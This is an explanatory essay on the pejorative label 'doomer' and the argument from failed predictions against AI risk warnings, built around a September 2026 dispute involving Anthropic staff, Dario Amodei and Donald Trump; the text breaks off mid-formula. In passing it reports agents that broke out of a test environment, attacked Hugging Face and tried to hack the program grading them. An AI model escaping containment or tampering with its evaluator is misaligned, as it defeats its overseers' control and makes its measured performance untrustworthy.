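# The "doomer" label and the use of failed predictions against AI risk researchers

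## AI risk warnings and the word "doomer"

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative name for someone who thinks artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe, whatever probability they give it. Politicians, investors and journalists apply it especially to AI risk researchers, who study whether advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. A related accusation is alarmism, which means overstating a danger relative to the evidence. People who make either accusation often cite an earlier prediction that failed. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They did not, and critics conclude that the people who now warn about AI are probably wrong too. This argument from failed predictions infers that a new warning is likely to fail because earlier ones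 did. It is much older than modern AI, and in September 2026 the president of the United States used it against people who build AI.

### The exchange of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at practically everything, and "self-improving" means that the AI itself makes the next version better. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

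Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that they admit more fear in private than they do to the press. Two colleagues backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising very capable systems, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports all three statements, along with the critics' standard reply that the companies are hyping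 their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them.

This argument was old. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing, and attributed the difference in reception to Coxon's reach and a public more ready to listen.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on the industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, then setting common limits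 among companies in democratic countries, then attempting a global agreement. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

Asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, Donald Trump answered "No, I don't have any", and said his worry was losing the race with China. Constantin (2026) collects that week's statements in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. On Monday 14 September Trump posted about AI six times, by AFP's count in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax, named himself the "Hoax Buster", called opponents of AI and data centres traitors, and said the only guardrail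 AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In one post he wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same people who said a short time ago that it "would be extinguished by 'Climate Change'". Eastman (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*.

A week later, on 21 September, Trump wrote that the people who now warn that AI "is going to kill us" are the same ones who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming. The twelve-year figure comes from press coverage of a 2018 United Nations climate report. He called the AI warnings even more of a hoax than climate change and said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, though the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse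 warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes the post at length.

### What AI risk researchers claim

The extinction claim concerns systems that do not exist yet. Even Axios, whose editors found the September warnings frightening, told readers that nobody was describing an imminent threat. The worry is about where a process with several steps leads.

Coxon expects AI systems that can "hack anything", overturn any field overnight and acquire real power and resources, and he sees no sign of progress slowing. Progress could speed up further if AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks it has begun across the industry.

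Developers train models to score well on tasks, and a model can learn to do so in ways nobody wanted. Amodei's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the "grader", the program that evaluated their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei infers that a more capable swarm with the same defects could have done catastrophic damage. The last step in the argument is that a company that stops to fix such defects risks losing ground to a competitor that does not.

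Extinction is the most extreme of these risks. Amodei also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism by people who misuse AI, and serious economic disruption. A critic can take all of those seriously and still dispute any step in the argument for extinction, or think that it fails well before that point. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, asks how exactly AI would kill everyone, complains that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence, and says that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. That last claim goes too far, since Amodei is describing work that AI systems already do at his own company, though whether it will lead to runaway improvement is an open question. Jones has a point about the missing detail. Axios's editors, who thought it reckless to ignore the warnings, also called them vague and "impossible to validate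 or appraise".

### A probability, a conditional forecast and a dated prediction

People in this dispute often reply to one kind of statement as if it were another, so it is useful to distinguish between them.

Hubinger gave a stated probability. AI risk researchers have a half-joking name for such figures, p(doom): a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A figure of 10% is also a statement that catastrophe probably won't happen. What would ten uneventful years show about it? Imagine a reader who gives equal credence to a worrier, who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at *p*, and to a sceptic, who puts it at zero. If 2036 arrives with everyone still alive, the reader's credence in the worrier should become

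(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + 1).

If *p* is 10%, credence in the worrier falls from 50% to 0.9 divided by 1.9, or about 47%. If *p* is 99%, it falls to about 1%. The same quiet decade would therefore discredit a forecaster who was nearly certain of doom but barely change Hubinger's credibility.

This is also a problem for Hubinger, because it is hard to hold anyone to a claim that almost no outcome could disprove. Weather forecasters earn trust because they give thousands of probabilities, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 10% of the days when they forecast a 10% chance. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be alive afterward to do it. Outsiders have to judge the reasoning behind the probability, or the forecaster's record on smaller questions.

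Amodei's essay contains a conditional forecast. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at the current rate and that the agents remain about as misaligned as they were. If no such botnet appears by September 2027 because companies slowed down or repaired the agents, that would not make the forecast wrong, because its conditions would not have been met. A forecaster could abuse this by finding an unmet condition after every miss, so the conditions should be ones that outsiders can check. Outsiders can roughly measure capability, but "a similar level of misalignment" is much harder to measure.

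The simplest kind of prediction is that something will happen by a certain date. If it hasn't happened by then, the forecaster was wrong and should lose credibility. People have made such predictions about AI. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, but it wasn't. "We'll all be dead in twelve years" is also a dated prediction, whoever said it.

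Coxon's sentence gives a deadline, the end of the decade, but it uses the verb "could" and reports what other people believe. Without "could", it would be a dated prediction that would very likely fail, even in the view of most people who share his fears. Readers quickly dropped the word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims about language models, titled his September reply "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030", which denies a stronger claim than the one in Coxon's post. Jones made a smaller error in the other direction by turning Hubinger's "more than 10%" into a 10% chance. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all written "could", but Trump described his opponents as saying that AI "is going to destroy the World" on 14 September and that it "is going to kill us" on 21 September.

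The change matters for the comparison with climate. A failed dated prediction looks like good evidence against a new dated prediction from the same people, but it is a different and weaker kind of evidence against a probability of 10% or a forecast of what happens if nobody acts.

### Where the word comes from

Insults for people who predict disaster are old, and the AI version borrows from several of them. In 1972 John Maddox, then editor of the journal *Nature*, published *The Doomsday Syndrome*, an attack on Ehrlich and other environmental writers for exaggerating. The title presented their warnings as a medical condition to be explained more than an argument to be answered.

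In disputes over natural resources during the next decade or two, people who expected shortages were called "doomsters" and their opponents "cornucopians". The best-known cornucopian was the economist Julian Simon. "Doomer" itself became common in the 2000s on web forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then permanently decline. Doomers on these forums expected industrial society to collapse as a result and saw little chance of preventing it. Some openly called themselves doomers. Around 2018, an internet meme showing a cartoon of a despondent young man in a black woollen hat spread the term to people who had never thought about peak oil.

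Critics of AI warnings at first used other words. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had spoken of an AI apocalypse, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI the month before. "Doomer" became the usual term from about 2022, when chatbots reached the general public and a Silicon Valley movement called effective accelerationism began to campaign for faster development and needed a name for its opponents.

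The word "doomer" still suggests fatalism because of its earlier use about peak oil, and this fits AI risk researchers badly. Someone who resigns publicly to get two companies to change course does not think the outcome is settled. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability "could greatly reduce the risk". The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers about their beliefs, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that accelerationists have made the word almost a slur for people who want to slow or regulate technology. She said it suggests someone who is pessimistic, "low agency" and sceptical of technology in general. According to Sun, a doomer is about the lowest-status thing to be in Silicon Valley, and she has seen the word work as "an extremely effective insult" in Washington.

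The label also covers a very wide range of views. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at one end, with a 2025 book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hubinger, at somewhat more than 10%, presumably expects humanity to survive. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good), says some developers put the chance at a few percent. Amodei runs one of the companies building AI and thinks it might cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, yet he reports that people accuse him of "doomerism" too. A listener who hears the label learns that someone thinks catastrophe is possible, but not how likely they think it is, which is most of what the listener would want to know.

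### Alarmist, Luddite, hoax, criti-hype

People make several other accusations alongside "doomer", and they often switch from one to another in the middle of an argument, even though each accusation needs a different answer.

| Word | What the speaker alleges | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | The person thinks AI may cause a catastrophe (often with a hint that they have given up) | The probability they state, and what they propose to do |
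| Alarmist | The warning overstates the danger relative to the evidence | The evidence about the danger |
| Luddite | The person opposes new technology as such | Their record with technology |
| Hoax | The people warning know that the danger is not real | Signs of sincerity, such as what the warning cost them |
| Criti-hype | The criticism works as an advertisement for the technology's power | Who gains from it, and whether the technology is that powerful |

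The charge of Luddism, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, is the weakest against this group, because Coxon trained frontier models professionally and Hubinger and Marks work at a company that sells them.

Calling the warnings a "hoax" is an accusation of dishonesty, and there is some evidence against it in Coxon's case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested in November, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. If he had been running a hoax to enrich himself, he would have waited for the equity to vest. This rules out one motive for Coxon, but not for colleagues who stayed or for Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A sincere person can also be an alarmist, and Coxon's conviction is not evidence that AI will kill anyone.

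Criti-hype is the most interesting of the five charges, because the people who make it are often hostile to the industry. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021, mainly for academics and journalists who take a company's boasts at face value and present them as threats instead of promises. Jones applies it to companies whose exaggerated self-criticism promotes the power of their own products, since software that might end the world can presumably also do a customer's routine work. Jones supports the charge with a list of failed forecasts from technology executives, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Musk's that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Most of these were promises rather than warnings. They are a reason to doubt executives' claims about how powerful their products will be, so they bear on the AI warnings only where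 those warnings depend on predictions of capability.

Some critics of the extinction warnings are neither doomers nor optimists. Jones writes that "the existential threat is very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", referring to AI that helps build bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He also lists copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and fears that inflated talk of extinction will lead the public to discount all of these dangers. Marcus disputes the extinction claims but has for years urged governments to regulate AI, including before a US Senate committee in 2023. Natasha Lennard, writing in The Intercept in September 2026, rejected the extinction story but treated other harms of AI as serious.

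In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to who gets to decide how fast AI development goes. Anthropic is currently winning that race, is preparing to go public, and has talked of a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf argues that readers should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. He criticizes an AI risk warning without calling anyone names, and his criticism would hold whether p(doom) were 1% or 50%.

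Trump's version is hard to reconcile with the criti-hype version. Critics of regulatory capture, in which large firms use rules to keep out smaller ones, say that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for regulation because it would help them. Trump tried to raise suspicion by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", a question Stan (2026) quotes in full in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. But if the rules really would ruin the companies, self-interest is a poor explanation of why their leaders want them, and sincere fear seems a better one.

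### When the label does the work of an argument

One way to test a use of "doomer" is to remove the word and see whether an argument remains. David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who became Trump's adviser on AI, has used the word both with an argument and without one.

In August 2025 Sacks, then White House special adviser for AI and crypto, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and mostly went on to argue the point. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* sets out his arguments: five American companies were competing closely at the frontier, so no single one had all the power; open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost; specialised applications were dividing up the work; and models still could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt and check them. He conceded that the situation could change. These arguments do not depend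 on the word "doomer", and readers can compare them with events. Sacks used the label as loose shorthand for a specific scenario, in which a single system races ahead of the rest and takes everything, though many people he would call doomers fear something else.

In November 2025, Sacks, by then commonly described as Trump's "AI czar", used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for a network of wealthy donors and the organisations they fund, which he said had made Americans distrust AI. The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" and makes a claim about money and influence, not about whether AI is dangerous. Adelstein told Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that some wealthy people agreeing the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". By September 2026, Sacks and his co-hosts were suggesting that the new wave of warnings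 was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), which still calls him an influential adviser to the president. Calling the warnings a psyop, like calling them a syndrome, offers a reason why people make them and lets the accuser skip the question of whether they are true.

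There are also arguments for using the word. AI risk researchers brought "doom" into the conversation themselves, and those who trade estimates of p(doom) at conferences are poorly placed to object to "doomer". A short name is also useful, because headlines have little room and "AI risk researcher" does not fit a chief executive or a protester. Basu uses "AI doomerism" simply as the name of a position. The word fairly describes people who think catastrophe is close to certain if development continues, whether or not it is rude.

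The contempt in "doomer" can also stand for a real argument. Sun reconstructed the accelerationists' reasoning with some sympathy. In their view, every wave of technology brought disruption but eventually led to growth and prosperity, and people who would give that up for fear of an apocalypse would have kept everyone on the farm. This is an argument from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and people who both know the argument can use "doomer" as shorthand for it. But if the listener doesn't know the argument, or the speaker doesn't have one, calling Hubinger a doomer conveys that he need not be answered. His 10% estimate then goes unexamined, though it would be worth asking why it isn't 1% and what evidence would lead him to lower it.

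Trump's posts do slightly better on the test than their tone suggests. He did not write "doomer" in the passages the press quoted; the word came from Basu's headline. He repeatedly wrote "hoax", and most of the 14 September posts contain little else. But the 21 September sentence still contains an inference without its insults: certain people predicted a catastrophe, it did not happen, the same people are predicting another one, and so nobody should believe them.

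## The argument from failed predictions, premise by premise

Plenty of people who dislike Trump make the same inference. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, confesses to some discomfort at agreeing with him, but agrees anyway that the alarm is excessive, because the history of technology is "littered with apocalyptic warnings". In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Past predictions of catastrophe failed.
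2. Warnings about AI belong to the same class as those predictions.
3. A warning that belongs to this class is probably false.
4. So warnings about AI are probably false.
5. So people may disregard them.

Past failures are the critics' only evidence that the next warning is probably false. To conclude that nobody needs to listen, critics must also assume, though they seldom say so, that people can safely ignore whatever is probably false. This assumption matters because Hubinger could agree that AI probably won't kill everyone and still object to that conclusion.

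Scholars have paid little attention to this argument, even though a president uses it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the three objections they consider most popular: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real problem is human frailty, and that humanity will have several checkpoints at which to stop a dangerous AI. The argument from failed predictions is not among the three, though the paper does not present its list as complete.

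Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts several dozen objections into six categories and has no entry for failed predictions either. Two of the objections are similar. One is that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore cannot, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected as an example of a remark its speaker would soon regret. The other is that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity. Both rely on the lack of past disasters, not on the many past warnings that Trump starts from. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, come closer, with a section on using history to predict the future. They think that anyone who does so to defend scepticism about AI risk "stands on shaky ground".

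*Memetic Judo #1*, a blog post for people who worry about AI, gives the clearest short statement of the argument. It presents the argument as an induction: predictions of human extinction have never been correct, so new ones are dubious. The post calls this technically valid but weak. The argument is not valid in the logical sense, since its premises could be true and its conclusion false, but an induction can still be a good argument. How good this one is depends partly on whether the past failures count against the people making the predictions, the kind of claim or the method.

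### The same people

Trump's version of the argument is about the people making the predictions. In its strongest form, it relies on the common principle that someone who has often been wrong deserves less trust next time. That principle applies only if the same people made both sets of predictions, and in the posts that the press quoted, Trump named nobody who had predicted both a climate apocalypse and an AI one.

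Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, directs the argument at a better target, the people who work in AI. Ball argues that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. This version avoids the problem of identity because the failed predictions and the new ones come from the same industry. However, it needs a count of those predictions, including the ones that underestimated AI as well as the ones that overestimated it.

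Working in the AI industry could bias a forecaster toward either overstating or understating the danger. Pitcher thinks scare stories attract investment. Yampolskiy also sees a conflict of interest but expects it to make AI developers play down the danger, as tobacco and oil companies did. Swoboda and colleagues make the same observation about executives in those industries. If readers know only that someone has a financial stake in AI, they can't tell whether to adjust that person's estimate up or down.

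Discrediting the forecasters would not change how dangerous AI is. A smoke alarm that goes off at random gives no information about whether there is a fire. Likewise, if Coxon and Amodei turned out to be worthless as forecasters, readers should return to whatever probability seemed reasonable before they heard from either man, and that probability need not be zero.

### The same kind of claim

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) focuses more on the claims than on who makes them. Mueller is a political scientist who has long argued that governments and experts exaggerate threats to security, and he quotes examples from about a century. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells thought the end of everything we call life was close,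 the diplomat Joseph Grew was certain of a war with the Soviet Union, and the historian Arnold Toynbee believed the worst war was still to come. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most eminent scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. When the Cold War ended peacefully, Mueller writes, the alarmists moved on to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and now AI.

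This is the strongest version of the argument because the people who made the failed predictions were credible. Morgenthau knew his subject, meant what he wrote and could explain how the war would come about, but he was wrong. Coxon's intelligence, closeness to the technology and evident sincerity therefore don't guarantee that he is right.

Mueller also expects AI risk researchers to be harder to prove wrong. Morgenthau's certainty undermined his credibility as the years went by, but if humanity survives the next decade, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were "90 percent right". The complaint is partly fair, though humanity's survival should still count slightly in the sceptics' favour.

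In the essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the "latest in a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". He writes that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. He adds that some writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, from nuclear war through pollution, overpopulation and global warming to the fear that AI will "disassemble humanity for parts".

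### The same method

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, sees the same technique in *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* (a 1972 study based on a computer simulation called World3) and current AI forecasts. The forecaster finds something that is growing exponentially, extends the curve, and concludes that everyone dies if the growth continues. Computers make the result look objective. When parts of the forecast fail, believers point out that the exponential is still going up.

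There is a good mathematical reason to distrust such curves. Growth that has a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, on which something at level *x* grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*),

where *r* is the rate it would have with no ceiling and *K* is the ceiling. When *x* is 1% of *K*, it grows at 99% of the unlimited rate, and nobody looking at real, noisy data could tell the difference. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved and the bend is plain. A forecaster who fits an exponential to the early years can therefore get an excellent fit and still be badly wrong about the later ones.

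The AI forecasts don't need growth to continue for ever. As Yampolskiy points out, a limit on machine intelligence is no comfort if it lies above the human level. The risk depends on whether growth levels off before or after AI becomes dangerous, and a failed forecast about food supplies has no bearing on that. Although Recht has shown that an exponential fit is weak evidence for the warning, the failure of one exponential forecast is also weak evidence against another.

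Recht's second complaint works against dismissing the forecasts. It concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. Recht writes that such scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts", because their writers talk to engineers, listen to executives and write down what the companies want to build. This would explain why the forecasters get things right, and it makes their record somewhat less impressive. But companies are spending trillions of dollars to build this technology, whereas nobody was trying to bring about the famines predicted in *The Population Bomb*. A prediction that well-funded engineers will build what they say they will is, if anything, more likely to come true than the extrapolation of a trend that nobody controls. Recht ends by writing that the technologists' desires "are what should scare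 us".

### Did the past predictions fail?

Many past predictions of catastrophe did fail. The world war that Morgenthau predicted has not happened, and the famines that Ehrlich expected in the 1970s did not happen either. Some of the other cases on the critics' lists look less like failures when examined closely.

Lewis counts a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths as a false alarm, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit's figure may still have been too high, but a terrible pandemic began within months of the warning, which makes it a strange example of a false alarm. Lewis also lists the "energy crisis", which happened twice in the 1970s, and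 the "zombie apocalypse", which few people have predicted outside fiction.

Mueller's earliest example has a similar problem. The next war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people in Europe. European civilisation survived, so the prediction as worded was false, but dismissing it as alarmism would have been a far worse mistake than believing it. A tally that records only "true" or "false" doesn't distinguish an exaggerated prediction from a baseless one.

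The Spectator's *No sacred cows* calls the people who warn about AI "new Jeremiahs" and says they appeared just as the market for climate alarmism collapsed. The biblical Jeremiah correctly warned that Babylon would destroy Jerusalem.

The lists also leave out warnings that proved right. Doctors who linked smoking to lung cancer around 1950 were correct, and tobacco now kills more than 7 million people a year. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. It did, for decades, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. None of these warnings was about extinction,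 but neither were most of the predictions that critics cite, including Ehrlich's.

### Hand-picked examples

The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, wrote about this habit in exasperation after reading an online thread in which someone argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that a halibut is a fish. The coffee example was also a poor one, since kings and queens had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, as some of them did.

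Alexander then considered more charitable readings. The story might show that fears can be mistaken, but this refutes only someone completely certain of disaster. Or the speaker might want to remind listeners of other panics they have heard of, so that they assume this is one more. That would be a sensible rule of thumb if baseless panics were more common than ignored dangers. To know that, someone would have to count both, which Alexander described as somewhere between never done and impossible in principle. He conceded that if people had to produce such a count before arguing from examples, they would have to give up most of what they say.

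Alexander also found this fault in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, who has long warned about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's point is that experts who call superintelligence impossible may be wrong too. Alexander had thought this a useful warning against overconfidence until he noticed that it has the same form as the coffee argument. It infers that one thing may be possible because somebody was once wrong to call another thing impossible. The tobacco and ozone examples have the same limitation, since they show only that some warnings come true, which nobody denied.

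Alexander's mockery applies better to the coffee thread than to Mueller, who offers a series of cases from one field rather than one odd example. A critic could also reply that nobody claims every warning is false, only that people are biased towards apocalyptic thinking, and that testing this requires an unbiased sample rather than counterexamples.

In a partial count for a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 environmental and health warnings that critics had called false alarms, and concluded that only four clearly were. The agency favours precaution, and a sample made up only of alleged false alarms can't show what share of all warnings come true. Still, the result suggests that lists of famous false alarms need checking.

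Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why a hand-picked example should change so little. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI is dangerous) / (probability of the evidence if AI is safe).

The evidence here is that a critic can name a warning that failed. A critic could name *The Population Bomb* whether or not AI is dangerous, because the 1968 book's predictions failed for reasons unrelated to AI. The probability of the evidence is therefore close to 1 in both cases. Suppose it is 0.99 if AI is dangerous and 1 if it is not. The example then lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 9.9%.

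By contrast, evidence that is five times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't would take the same reader from 10% to about 2%. Years of tests in which models became steadily easier to control as they became more capable might be evidence of that strength. A random sample of past warnings could also move the estimate, because nobody would know in advance how it would turn out, whereas a list compiled by looking for failures was almost certain to contain them.

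### Which past cases does AI resemble?

Even someone drawing a fair sample would first have to choose a reference class to sample from. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class, and any given warning belongs to many classes with very different base rates.

The critics disagree about the most important case. Mueller and Palladium treat nuclear war as a leading example of a predicted doom that never arrived. Lewis excludes nuclear weapons from the series because he thinks they are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that a war with thousands of warheads would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and that the missiles would have arrived in less than 40 minutes. These are good reasons, but if he exempts one technology because of what it can do, it is hard to see why he should not also examine what AI can do. Instead,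 he writes that the question is not whether the people warning about AI are right, "since they are not", and moves on to why they say such things.

People who worry about AI also use reference classes. One of their arguments is that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, the older species eventually died out, so the base rate for being replaced by a more intelligent successor is close to 100%. This argument is no more secure than the critics' version, because the cases are few, the causes are uncertain, and "replaced" is too simple a word when modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. Swapping one convenient reference class for another is common enough to have a nickname, "reference class tennis".

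Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to avoid relying on any single reference class by combining many. One class covers the share of species that go extinct when a newly capable species arises, and draws on the large animals that vanished shortly after humans arrived. Freitas Groff rates each class for how credible and informative it is, then uses a weighted geometric mean to combine the results. A single zero would make the mean zero whatever the other classes showed, so the method replaces any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value.

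Weighting several classes is more honest than picking one, but the weights are partly a matter of intuition, and they strongly affect the estimate. For example, if one class suggests a 1% chance of disaster and another suggests 50%, the weighted geometric mean is about 2% when the first gets 80% of the weight and about 23% when the second does, so two careful people using the same historical data could disagree by a factor of ten.

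A sensible reference class would at least be limited to predictions that failed for reasons that also apply to AI. Food production grew faster than Ehrlich expected, so his failure is informative about AI if something comparable will get humanity out of trouble again. Something may, but a critic has to say what that would be. Mueller's candidate comes from a *New York Times* editorial, which he quotes with approval, arguing that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. This hopeful reading of the Cold War may be right, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. If nuclear war was avoided partly because people recognised the danger and acted, the record is a reason to take the next danger seriously, and Amodei is asking for this kind of restraint.

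### What fifty failures would show

Even if the critics could settle on a class, they would still have to turn a string of failures into a probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the 18th century. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will occur next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each failure makes the high rates less plausible but never rules out the low ones. The formula gives the average of all the rates, weighted by how plausible each one is. After 50 warnings and no catastrophe, that average is 1/52, or about 1.9%.

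| Warnings that failed | Warnings that came true | Probability for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 14.3% |
| 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 3 | 7.3% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.2% |

Fifty is an illustrative number, not an actual count. A critic could object that the rule is too generous to the warnings, since it starts by giving them an even chance of being right, and few people would give a street-corner prophet that chance. On the other hand, adding just three successes to the fifty failures, such as the warnings about tobacco, leaded petrol and ozone, almost quadruples the result.

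The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and many aren't. Grew, Toynbee and Morgenthau all feared another great war after 1945. That war never came, which made all three wrong at once, so their predictions shouldn't count as three separate failures. If fifty quotations come down to five independent predictions, the probability rises from 1.9% to 14.3%, which is above Hubinger's minimum. Mueller's version of the argument is a reason to start with a low probability, but we can't tell how low without defining more carefully what counts as a case.

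A further difficulty is that if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Every living critic will therefore find that such predictions have always failed, whether the world was safe all along or just lucky. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer can see. Suppose that fifty past warnings of extinction had each had a real 10% chance of coming true. The chance of surviving all fifty would be about 0.5% (0.9^50), but any survivors would see the same record of false alarms as people in a world that had been safe all along.

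Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but should still wonder whether they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers were smaller than people feared. Others reply that survivors learn nothing from a fact they were certain to observe. Leslie's story seems persuasive. If he is right, critics may go on counting failed predictions of extinction, but they still can't count them as evidence about a technology that did not exist at the time.

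The selection effect also doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave many survivors to record them, such as famines, pandemics and conventional wars. Most of the failed predictions on the critics' lists were of this kind, and for those, the absence of a catastrophe is ordinary evidence.

### When a warning is probably false

Suppose the critics are right so far, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1.9%. May people disregard the warning? That depends on what they would do if they heeded it. A precaution that costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the loss is greater than

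*C* / *L*.

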